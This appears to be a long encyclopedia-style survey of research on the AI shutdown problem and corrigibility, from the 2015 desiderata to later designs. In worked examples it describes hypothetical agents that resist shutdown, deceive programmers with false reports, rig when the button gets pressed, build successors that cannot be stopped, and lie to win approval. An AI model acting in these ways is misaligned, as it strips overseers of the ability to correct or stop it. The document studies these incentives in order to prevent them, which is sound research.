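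The other shortcut is to add penalties for deceiving the programmers, blocking the button and so on. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think code that runs such a search is dangerous even if the search is likely to fail. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no reason to resist, so all five desiderata concern the agent's reasons rather than external restraints such as locks or guards.

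### Three steps and one number

In the model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The first action may affect the chance of a press. The agent chooses both actions to maximise expected utility, and it chooses the first knowing how it will choose the second.

The programmers supply two utility functions, N and S. N describes the agent's normal goal as well as they can, but they want a shutdown button because they don't fully trust it. S rewards shutting down. In the simplest version, it assigns a fixed utility to shutting down and a lower utility to anything else. The programmers must combine N and S into a single function U that satisfies the five desiderata. The obvious way is to let U equal N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does.

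The size of that reward matters a great deal. For example, an agent that runs a factory might expect a value of 10 from working normally if nobody presses the button, with a 50% chance that somebody will. It could also reassure the programmers with a false report, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either trick reduces its production by one unit.

| First action | Value if no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility, shutdown reward 0 | Reward 10 | Reward 20 |
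|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Reassure falsely | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 0, the agent does best by protecting itself from the button, and with a reward of 20, by getting someone to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. If an action makes a press less likely at some loss to the agent, the agent will still prefer it to behaving normally when the reward is low enough (Theorem 1). The same holds for actions that make a press more likely when the reward is high enough (Theorem 2). The second failure can be dangerous even though the agent ends up switched off, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something terrible so that its programmers will press it.

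In the factory, working normally is best for the agent when the reward lies between 7.75 and 10.25. That range narrows as the agent loses less by manipulation. If either trick loses it only a tenth of a unit, the reward has to lie between about 9.78 and 10.03. As the loss approaches zero, the only safe reward is 10, which is what the agent could have had if nobody had pressed the button.

A programmer can't fix that number in advance because the agent's prospects change. If a large order raises the value of normal work to 100, a shutdown reward of 10 is far too low, and the agent has a strong reason to guard the button. If the machines break down and normal work is worth 2, the same reward is too high.

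### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

Armstrong (2010) had already found a way to make the reward adjust itself, in *Utility indifference*. He imagines an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. The explosives alone offer little protection, because a clever system that means to defect will first take control of the detonator or the person. But if the system valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, it would have no reason to do this. It would probably leave the detonator alone, since the simplest plan has the best chance of success.

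His method doesn't require understanding what the system's utility function rewards. It takes a random event with two outcomes and groups possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within each group, it leaves the utilities of worlds with one outcome unchanged and shifts the utilities of worlds with the other outcome, all by the same amount, so that the two sets have equal averages. Nothing the system learns or does before the event can then make it prefer one outcome.

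*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) changes what the system values instead of trying to convince it that the button will never work. The paper leaves the system's beliefs alone because "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and because false beliefs in a very powerful system could have unpredictable effects. In this version, the random event happens on the wire that carries the shutdown signal, almost always letting the signal through and very rarely blocking it.

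Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their three-step model, using the press itself as the event. Write a for the first action, and E[… | …, a] for the average value the agent expects under the stated condition once it has taken a. Let

U = N if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a) if somebody does

where f(a) is a correction still to be found. For the agent to be indifferent, the two cases must have the same expected value, whatever the first action was:

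E[N | no press, a] = E[S + f(a) | press, a]

Since f(a) depends only on the first action, it is a constant once that action is over, and it can come out of the average. This leaves

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

The first term is a bonus that gives the agent what it would have gained if nobody had pressed the button, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty that takes away whatever the agent expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

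The definition of f isn't circular, even though the expected value of S depends on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which contains f. f(a) adds the same amount to U whichever second action the agent takes, so it can't change which one is best. One can therefore work out the second action from S alone and then calculate f.

In the factory, working normally is now worth 10 and each of the two tricks is worth 9, whether or not anyone presses the button. So the agent works normally, whatever the original shutdown reward was. If the large order arrives, the bonus rises with it.

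### What indifference leaves open

After the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly as an agent with utility function S would (Theorem 3), so it shuts down. It also won't give up anything, however small, just to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). Before it sees the button, it behaves like an agent that pursues N and believes that nobody will press it (Theorem 5). This behavior satisfies the desideratum about shutting down and, on one reading, the one about otherwise pursuing the normal goal.

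Theorem 4 does not also deal with preventing and causing a press, though it seems to. Its proof shows that the agent picks its first action to maximise E[N | no press, a]. An agent can raise this expected value by producing more, or by arranging for the button to go unpressed only when things have gone well.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin. The agent's normal goal gives it 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected utility is

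0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

It could instead build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so on condition that there is no press, heads is certain:

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin is as likely to land tails as before, and the agent shuts down when it does. But the bonus then gives the agent 10, as if the coin had landed heads. This violates the desideratum against causing a press.

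The desideratum against preventing a button press fails in the same way. Suppose somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads. If the arm stays and the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed tails, so the agent expects 0. It expects 5 if it removes the arm, so it does. In a more serious case, an agent might notice that people tend to shut it down whenever it gets what it considers very good news, and try to change those people. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that its programmers will press the button for it.

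The correction term meets only necessary conditions. Soares and colleagues had warned that their formal description covers only some manipulative actions, those that sacrifice some of the normal goal to shift the chance of a press. In the example, building the arm sacrifices none of that goal, and it changes *when* the button is pressed. They compare the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which David Lewis criticised for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". They thought the problem might be fixed by some form of counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent asks what would have happened without the press instead of looking only at the cases where there is none, but they left the details for later.

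Armstrong's 2010 formula isn't open to this exact trick. It compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event, and by then the coin has landed. After tails, the agent therefore gets the same from being shut down as from carrying on, which is nothing. However, it still behaves as if a successful shutdown were impossible, and Soares and colleagues note that it will therefore accept bad gambles.

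Fixed weights don't help either. Arbital describes an agent that always gives the no-press case a weight of 75% and the press case 25%, whatever their real probabilities. In the example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then never hits in the no-press case, so the plan scores well even though it does nothing to stop the asteroid.

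### A proof about bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* later isolated what these failures have in common. The proof uses two conditions that both seem reasonable for an agent that should not care about some event. The first is that if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The second, a weak form of indifference, is that if one action does better than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, however much it changes the chance of the event.

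Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who will probably talk the king he visits into surrendering, so that country has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
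|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, the sensible bet is on Southland. But a bet on Southland pays 0.1 more, whoever wins, if the courier takes it to Southland, so the agent must prefer to send him there. Once he is going to Southland, the sensible bet is on Northland. That bet pays 0.1 more, whoever wins, if he takes it to Northland, which returns the agent to where it started, so its preferences are circular.

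So no agent with consistent preferences can meet both conditions in every situation. Weak indifference is one way to formalize the two desiderata against preventing and causing a press, and sensible betting is one way to formalize part of the demand that the agent pursue its normal goal. The proof rules out any design that must satisfy all of them in those forms, but not a design that violates one condition in a limited and harmless way. The agent with the correction term violates sensible betting to an unlimited degree. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely.

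### Successors that must also stop

The correction term completely fails the desideratum about successors. Suppose the agent is writing software for the heavy machinery at the start of a construction project. It can include a feature that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button, or leave that feature out and finish slightly sooner. Say the normal goal gives 99 with the feature and 100 without it, and S gives 0 if everything halts and −1,000,000 if the machines keep running after a press.

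| Software | N, if no press | S, if press | Correction f | U, if press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt | 99 | 0 | 99 − 0 = 99 | 99 |
| Machines keep running | 100 | −1,000,000 | 100 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves the shutdown feature out. S assigns a heavy penalty if the machines won't stop, but the correction cancels that penalty and adds the extra unit of normal value. The agent therefore rates itself better off even if someone presses the button and the machines keep running. More generally, Theorem 6 shows that the agent prefers a first action that is even slightly better for the normal goal, no matter how much worse it is for shutting down. An agent that rewrites its own code will be just as unconcerned about its own shutdown behaviour.

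Arbital traces the failure to the minus sign in the correction. Whatever makes a shutdown go worse under S also makes the correction larger. Arbital's rule is therefore "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." Armstrong saw part of the danger in 2010. He thought a self-improving system would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another, but said this was not automatic and that keeping the system indifferent would need great care.

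The two papers from 2015 don't quite agree about how far Armstrong's version shares the problem. Soares and colleagues say it avoids this particular failure. Armstrong says his framework may need a small change to handle issues they raise, including subagents built without the machinery for accepting new values. He also accepts that his agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, which he calls "a feature of the setup, not a bug", since indifference requires it.

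A better formula could not remove the conflict, because the fourth and fifth desiderata themselves conflict. An agent that acts exactly like one pursuing only the normal goal until someone presses the button has to take the extra unit and leave out the halting feature. Any agent that keeps the feature gives up some of the normal goal before a press. So if "otherwise" in the fifth desideratum means "at all times before a press", the fifth contradicts the fourth whenever building a successor that stops achieves less of the normal goal than building one that doesn't.

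The word "otherwise" could mean something weaker, but then someone has to specify how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its successors obedient. Soares and colleagues had no answer, though they ruled out "at all costs" because an agent following that rule might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

### What counts as shutting down

Soares and colleagues assume throughout the paper that the programmers already have the function S, which defines a good shutdown, and they admit that this is unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world could save itself to disk and turn off the power. Shutdown is harder for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. If it releases all its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of it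 must stay active for hours or days after the order to stop. If it is told to dispose of dangerous materials first, it could follow the instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose.

This gap affects the other desiderata too. Whether a successor obeys shutdown commands depends on what counts as a shutdown, and the halting machines in the construction example pass only because someone has decided that halting is safe.

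### Whether the model was the right one

Some critics doubt that indifference is the right goal. A commenter on Arbital's page argued that the interest in corrigibility comes from an intuition that an agent should have the intellectual humility to allow for its own mistakes, and that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking that humility. Soares and colleagues had similarly written that a system would ideally somehow understand that it may be flawed, but that nobody was close to a formal model of this.

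Other critics object to modelling the agent as an expected-utility maximiser. In the discussion below *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that defends MIRI's view, one commenter says that building this kind of agent into the toy problem makes it "something between hard to reason about and unsolvable". He argues that people, companies and language models don't fit expected-utility theory well, so the difficulty may come from the theory. The post's author replies that a simplified problem may still be close enough to the truth for its lessons to apply. The 2015 paper allows that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though it names no replacement.

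*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later gave MIRI's own account. MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody came up with a really good idea. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* expresses some regret about presenting the problem as one of shutdown, when the real question was how an agent could let its observations of people change its preferences without trying to control those observations. It still defends working backward, on the grounds that someone who knows what a stable, correctable agent would look like has a better idea of what to train for and how to test it, even if training may not produce it.

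### The position in 2015

By then, the exercise had turned the wish for an agent that accepts correction into a problem on which a proposal could fail for stated reasons. One proposal had failed, and Soares and colleagues suspected, without proof, that no simple combination of N and S of the same form would do better. They had found a conflict between building stoppable successors and pursuing the normal goal without compromise, but they had no construction to offer. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent, and Nayebi (2026) still begins from the same five desiderata. *The Shutdown Problem* drops the assumption that, given any two outcomes, an agent must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them.

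## Later designs that claim to meet the switch-off requirements

Three later constructions are each meant to satisfy all five desiderata from 2015. The desiderata are written in ordinary language, so each designer had to decide what they mean before proving anything, and the theorems depend heavily on those decisions.

### A reward function inside the world

Holtman uses a reward function that scores each step the agent takes. The agent's utility is the sum of these scores, with later ones counting for less. In the 2015 model, the utility function sat outside the world, where nothing could alter it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent can lose or rewrite it, and argues that the older model partly explains why the 2015 agent seemed to have no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

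The test case is a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If it doesn't influence the people around it, they press a button after six steps, and each new petrol car then earns −2. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay as soon as it has any power to do so.

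The correction is a version of utility indifference, which compensates the agent for being stopped. Holtman calculates it from the state of the world at the moment of the press:

f = V(normal reward) − V(shutdown reward)

Here V is the total reward an agent with that reward function could expect from then on. Suppose four steps remain, and ignore the discount on later rewards. The factory would earn 4 × 20 = 80 from petrol cars if uninterrupted but only 4 × 10 = 40 from electric cars if corrected, so the agent gets a one-time reward of 40 when the button is pressed. It ends up with 80 either way, and lobbying only loses it a car. Like Armstrong's 2010 version, the formula also defeats the trick with the coin and the mechanical arm, because the coin has already landed when the button is pressed.

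This agent has a reason to keep its shutdown behaviour. If it rewrote itself to keep building petrol cars after the press, those four steps would score 4 × (−20) = −80. The correction would still subtract 40, the amount an agent with the original shutdown reward would have earned, so the total would be −80 + 80 − 40 = −40 instead of 80. In the 2015 formula, the subtracted term would have fallen to match the agent's new behaviour, cancelling the loss.

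The protection does not extend to other machines. If the agent builds a second assembly line that nobody can stop, both terms of the correction take that line as given, so the agent is indifferent to whether the line it builds can be stopped. Holtman therefore adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent must maintain whatever a minimally successful shutdown will need. A penalty of 10,000 applies whenever an agent with the shutdown reward, starting from the present state, could no longer reach a set minimum. With this penalty, the simulated agent builds a line it can stop. The penalty would not help with a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For that case, Holtman relies on the expectation that advanced agents will have an incentive to keep control of what they build, since they may need it for something else.

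Holtman says that the agent meets all six desiderata, but formally restates and proves only two of them. The first is that after the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one with only the shutdown reward. The second is that before the press, it acts like one with only the normal reward plus the penalty. The proof assumes that the agent always keeps its reward function intact, that the rewards don't depend on which function the agent is running, and that nothing else in the world reacts to which function it is running. Without the last assumption, the agent has a reason to build a device that would sabotage electric car production if it detected an agent running on the shutdown reward alone. The device would never go off, because the real agent runs on the combined function, but it would lower the subtracted term and so raise the compensation. Holtman also gives a more complex agent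 that does not need this assumption.

Whether the agent prevents or causes a button press depends on the hardware. In the simulation, the agent leaves the button alone if interfering reduces a step's production by 1%. If interfering doesn't change production, the agent is indifferent, and if interfering raises production by 1%, the agent either presses the button or disables it. Holtman suggests making interference require a lot of resources, for instance by having the agent stop unless a remote centre keeps sending it signed permission to continue.

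Holtman also shows that no agent can be corrigible in every possible world. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function, the agent requires more than 5,000 cars. But the penalty also lets anyone extort two cars from the agent by threatening to rewrite it, even if the threat isn't very credible. Holtman found in later work that an agent that provably meets all six desiderata may still lobby people for other reasons.

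### Five utilities in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts with an impossibility result: no single reward function can meet all five desiderata in every world of a certain kind. In these worlds, an agent earns nothing after it shuts down, a "rewire" move replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one, and some states that people consider catastrophic still earn a positive reward. An agent that maximises its total reward will refuse to shut down whenever carrying on is worth more than zero, rewire itself as soon as it can, and pass through a catastrophic state to reach a large enough reward. The rewire move resembles the cat's bribe, which Holtman excludes by assuming that the agent keeps its reward function.

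Nayebi responds by scoring five things separately, in a one-round game. The agent has a plan and can disable the off-switch and act, wait for a human to approve or refuse, or switch itself off. It may also send the human a message. The five scores, in order of priority, are:

1. Deference: 1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative.
2. Switch access: 0 if the agent's move leaves the chance of a working off-switch unchanged, and down to −1 if not.
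3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything in the message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: 0 if the move leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and down to −1 if not.
5. The task: anything from −B to B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores. For a higher priority always to win, the weights α₁ to α₅ must decrease and also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

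where c is the smallest impact penalty above zero. If B is 10 and c is 0.5, the weights 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1 will do. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the agent, a refusal is worth 0, and a human who knows the truth will refuse.

| Choice | Deference | Switch | Truth | Impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, tell the truth, accept refusal | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Wait, win approval with a lie | 100 | 0 | −60 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
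| Switch itself off | −100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Disable the switch and act | −100 | −80 | 60 | 0 | 10 | −110 |

The worst possible total for waiting is −20, which the agent gets if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and scores −10 on the task. The best possible total for not waiting is −30, so the agent always waits. Similar comparisons show that it never lies and never accepts an avoidable impact.

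Nayebi presents the separate scores as a way to get around the impossibility result. But the agent still maximises a single number, so it too would choose a rewire move if the reward were large enough. It avoids this problem because the game doesn't include such a move.

### What "wait for the human" leaves out

The 2015 list calls for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button. Nayebi proves that the agent always waits for the human when it can, but assumes that it will then obey. Under the rules of the game, if the agent has waited and the human says "off", the agent is off. If the agent has not waited, the human has no move.

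The fifth desideratum changes too. In 2015, the agent was to pursue its normal goal freely until someone pressed the button. This agent needs approval for everything it does, so it can serve the task only through its choice of message. In the proof, it considers the true messages with the least impact and chooses the one that leads to the best expected task score. It could therefore pick the true statements most likely to win approval. Nayebi addresses this in a workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, where the low-impact score is supposed to block messages that are true but mislead people into doing something irreversible. How well this works depends on which other goals the designers include in that score.

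The workshop version also corrects the definition of "off". The 2025 paper counted any state that follows a wait and a refusal as "off", so even a disconnected switch would have counted as working. Nayebi now records directly whether the agent is on or off.

Corrigibility in this sense doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, the plan is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. The agent properly asks the human, who approves everything, and then carries out the harmful plan.

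### Learned scores and modified agents

A real system would have to learn the five scores, and it would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact. The bound depends on the margins by which the safe choice wins each comparison, which are 10, 50 and 5 with the weights above:

P(failure) ≤ (1/10 + 1/50 + 1/5) × ε = 0.32ε

ε is the agent's planning error plus four times its largest error in estimating the weighted sum. To keep the probability of failure below one in a thousand, ε must stay below about 0.003, on a scale that runs from −300 to 170. The abstract speaks of mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem needs a limit on the error in *every* possible situation. Developers can measure an average on test data. A guarantee for situations they have never tested is much harder to get.

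The bound weakens quickly over several rounds. The proof requires the agent to discount the future steeply, or the designers to limit its rewards in some other way. In the example, a reward one round away must count for less than a fifth of the same reward now. The bound also contains a factor that grows at least fivefold with each round and exceeds 2.4 million after ten rounds. The theorem meets the fourth desideratum by definition, because it assumes that every agent this one creates inherits the same five scores.

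Somebody might also tamper with the agent. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. If such a checker existed, it could be given an agent that runs any other program P, does nothing else until P finishes, and then disables its off-switch. The checker's verdict would reveal whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular design is safe.

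Checking an agent's behavior over a fixed number of steps is possible in principle. Nayebi's method simulates the agent many times and estimates how often it misbehaves. The definition of safe requires a zero probability of misbehavior, but the method classifies the agent as safe if the estimate is below one in four. So an agent that disables its switch in one run out of a hundred would normally pass.

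In 2025, Nayebi called the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested a stand-in for each score in current language models, such as the probability that the model produces a stop signal. Nayebi reports no experiment in either version of the paper, and writes in the later one that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### A veto the agent is paid not to use

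*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) treats shutdown as one kind of goal update, in which the new goal is to shut down at once. It defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if legitimate update signals could not change that goal. The paper gives a method for turning an ordinary goal into a corrigible one.

The recipe starts by letting the agent choose, with every action, whether to accept or reject any update that arrives. An agent with an ordinary goal would then have no reason to cut wires or deceive anyone, because it could reject any update without penalty. The designers next estimate the long-run reward each action would earn under the original goal if the agent rejected updates. They give the agent that amount as an immediate reward, whether it accepts or rejects, and train it to care only about this immediate reward. Finally, they add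 a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose a plan is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch first costs 1, and people will try to stop the plan once they see it. With a bonus of 0.5, the values are:

| Action | Updates | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | Reject | 10 | 10 |
| Carry out the plan | Accept | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch first | Reject | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch first | Accept | 9 | 9.5 |

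The agent now starts the plan, leaves the switch alone and lets people stop it. Any positive bonus has this effect, since it only has to break the tie between accepting and rejecting. Errors in the long-run estimates don't remove the incentive to accept, because the same estimate appears on both sides of that comparison.

This design, too, rewards the agent as if nobody had interfered, but it avoids the reasoning that led the 2015 agent to build a mechanical arm. Hudson's agent considers what would happen if it refused to be updated, and refusing gives no evidence about how a coin will land. The agent also can't raise the reward by changing its own goal or beliefs, because the reward arrives after it has chosen an action but before it carries the action out.

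Hudson says that the basic recipe meets every desideratum except the one about successors. The guarantee holds only if the original goal places no value on avoiding updates for its own sake. Other ways of blocking an update must also have some downside for the agent, because otherwise it has no reason to avoid them. To show that the new goal performs as well as the old one until an update signal arrives, Hudson also assumes that the world responds to the agent in the same way whichever goal it has. That assumption might fail if people can read the agent's goal, though perhaps because they would cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent.

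For successors, the extended recipe penalizes the agent for creating any agent that is not itself corrigible, and the penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by doing so. The agent can also veto updates to all its descendants, so people can update a descendant only if every one of its ancestors agrees. The designers must already know which actions create an incorrigible agent. If their list omits such an action, the agent has a strong reason to take it. Hudson leaves the definition of a successor to future research.

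### Tests in two small grid worlds

Hudson trained small neural networks to move around a grid. In one experiment, the path to a goal crossed two tiles that usually shut the agent down, one legitimately and one not. Each tile had a button that could disable it, and the agent was supposed to disable only the illegitimate tile. With both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted a legitimate shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, which is close to the maximum because the signal was sent only 90% of the time. Ordinary agents accepted one in 6% of runs. Agents that had no veto never refused the signal, but in 62% of runs they disabled the legitimate tile instead, which the free veto is meant to make pointless.

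In the other experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted 95% to 98% of updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted about 5%. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted nearly as many when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% when it was scarce. They also tended to ignore ripe fruit next to them and go looking for an update, much as an agent with too high a shutdown reward tries to get its button pressed.

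Of the three constructions, only this one has experiments with trained agents. They show that a network can learn the transformed goal in a small world where the designers have already labelled the legitimate signals. Hudson proposes testing language models next.

### One aim or a long list

Some researchers think that a list of desiderata is the wrong way to specify corrigibility. In a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano described an AI system that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He expected this behavior from any agent that tries to do what its overseer would currently want, because overseers generally want to stay in control. He also argued that the first version wouldn't have to be exactly right, because a roughly corrigible agent would help its makers correct it further.

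Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, went further in a 2024 series of posts called *Corrigibility As Singular Target*, which proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Such an agent regards itself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to keep the people it serves able to find and fix its flaws. Accepting shutdown, telling the truth and building stoppable successors would all follow from that goal. The design would make the petrol-engine line stoppable without a reward function that mentioned engines. It would also avoid the conflict between obedient successors and the normal goal, because the agent would have no separate normal goal and would do tasks only as part of serving people who can correct it.

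Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list goes in the opposite direction. It appears in *Project Lawful*, a work of collaborative fiction, and sets out the principles an advanced civilisation would follow if it had to build a dangerous machine for one limited job. The job must be bounded in space, time and effort. The machine should optimise no harder than it needs to, have little effect on anything else, avoid modelling other minds, and make plans its operators can understand and check. The off-switch principle is broader than the 2015 one because it also requires an off-switch for everything the machine sets in motion. The fictional engineers consider the basic shutdown problem so elementary that nobody who has failed to solve it should build the machine.

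The last item on Yudkowsky's list is close to what Harms wants: a machine that understands corrigibility well enough to supply principles its makers forgot. The engineers advise against relying on it when time is short. It is harder to define than the other items, and anyone able to build and trust a machine with such deep understanding could aim for something better than corrigibility. Yudkowsky also disputes Christiano's optimism about a broad target. In *AGI Ruin*, another 2022 piece, he argues that accepting correction conflicts with the habits that make a general problem-solver effective, so an agent may not keep the trait as it becomes more capable.

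Harms replies that many items on such lists are aspects of one simple idea, and that an agent with other goals has a reason to work around each separate rule. The two approaches don't fully match, however, because a machine that avoids modelling other minds would find it hard to judge whether people can still correct it.

The single aim also needs a precise definition before anyone can check a design against it. Harms proposed a mathematical one based on how much power people have over the agent. In *Serious Flaws in CAST* (2025), he still defended the aim but withdrew the definition, having come to think that building an agent based on it would be disastrous.

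## Agents trained to have no preference about when they stop

In the 2024 paper *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gave a shorter list of requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley drops the 2015 requirement about successors and the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. The paper assumes only a few separate conditions on the agent's preferences, so a reader can check which of them an agent would have to break.

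### When an agent will interfere with the button

In Thornley's setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. For example, the chance of a press might be 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent gives up nothing by interfering, and interfering doesn't change what happens after a press or what happens if there is no press.

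The theorem is about lotteries over trajectories. A trajectory is one complete course of an agent's actions and their results, up to the moment it shuts down. A lottery gives each of several trajectories some probability. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges its options by what it expects to do or get next.
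3. It doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. Two trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere are equally good to it.
4. It doesn't care if probability moves between two lotteries that it ranks as exactly equal.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

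From these assumptions, Thornley proves that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it to be pressed will reliably try to cause a press. Because the agent thinks ahead, it sees its three options as a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of the unpressed outcome. If it prefers that outcome, even slightly, then by the sixth assumption it prefers the 90% chance. The other assumptions are needed because the outcomes differ a little depending on which option the agent chooses, if only in the record of what it did.

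To be safe under these assumptions, the agent must therefore have no preference between the two outcomes. A second theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or ranks them as exactly equal. For example, suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts can have a short or a long trajectory, with zero to five facts in either, and prefers more facts to fewer for a given length. If it ranks a short trajectory with three facts as equal to a long one with two, it must prefer a long trajectory with three facts to the short one. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long trajectory, so at most six of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

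Another theorem addresses the objection that an agent usually has to give something up to interfere. Any agent with complete preferences that is patient enough to give up a little now for more later will, in some cases, accept a loss now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the larger the loss it will accept.

### Which assumption to drop

An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of these assumptions. *The Shutdown Problem* uses them to search for a solution, considering for each whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether doing so would help.

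Most ways of breaking these assumptions have obvious problems. An agent that doesn't think one step ahead, or that doesn't prefer better chances of getting what it wants, would be of little use. Inconsistent rankings don't obviously make an agent any safer. Armstrong's utility indifference breaks the first assumption, and the 2015 paper had already shown some of the ways it goes wrong. Developers could also break the third by training an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but "interfering" is a complicated idea. It includes avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user but not by satisfying the user. Developers would find it hard to be sure that the agent's dislike was general and strong enough.

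That left completeness, which Thornley chose to drop. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) drew a different lesson from the same results. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they give the shutdown instruction strict priority over every task, much as Nayebi's ranked scores do.

### Preferences with gaps

A longer post by Thornley, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, distinguishes two ways of having no preference. Someone offered two envelopes with three dollars in each is indifferent, and one more dollar in either envelope would settle the choice. But if someone can't decide between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, a slightly higher salary for the accountant probably wouldn't settle it. Thornley calls this second kind a preferential gap, which an agent with complete preferences can't have.

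Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have a gap wherever the time of shutdown differs. The condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, and it has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same length of time.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which it shuts down after different lengths of time.

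Here, an agent's preferences are defined by its behaviour. It prefers A to B if it would always choose A over B, and it has no preference if it would sometimes choose A and sometimes B. Developers can therefore test whether an agent meets the POST requirement by offering it choices and counting how often it picks each option.

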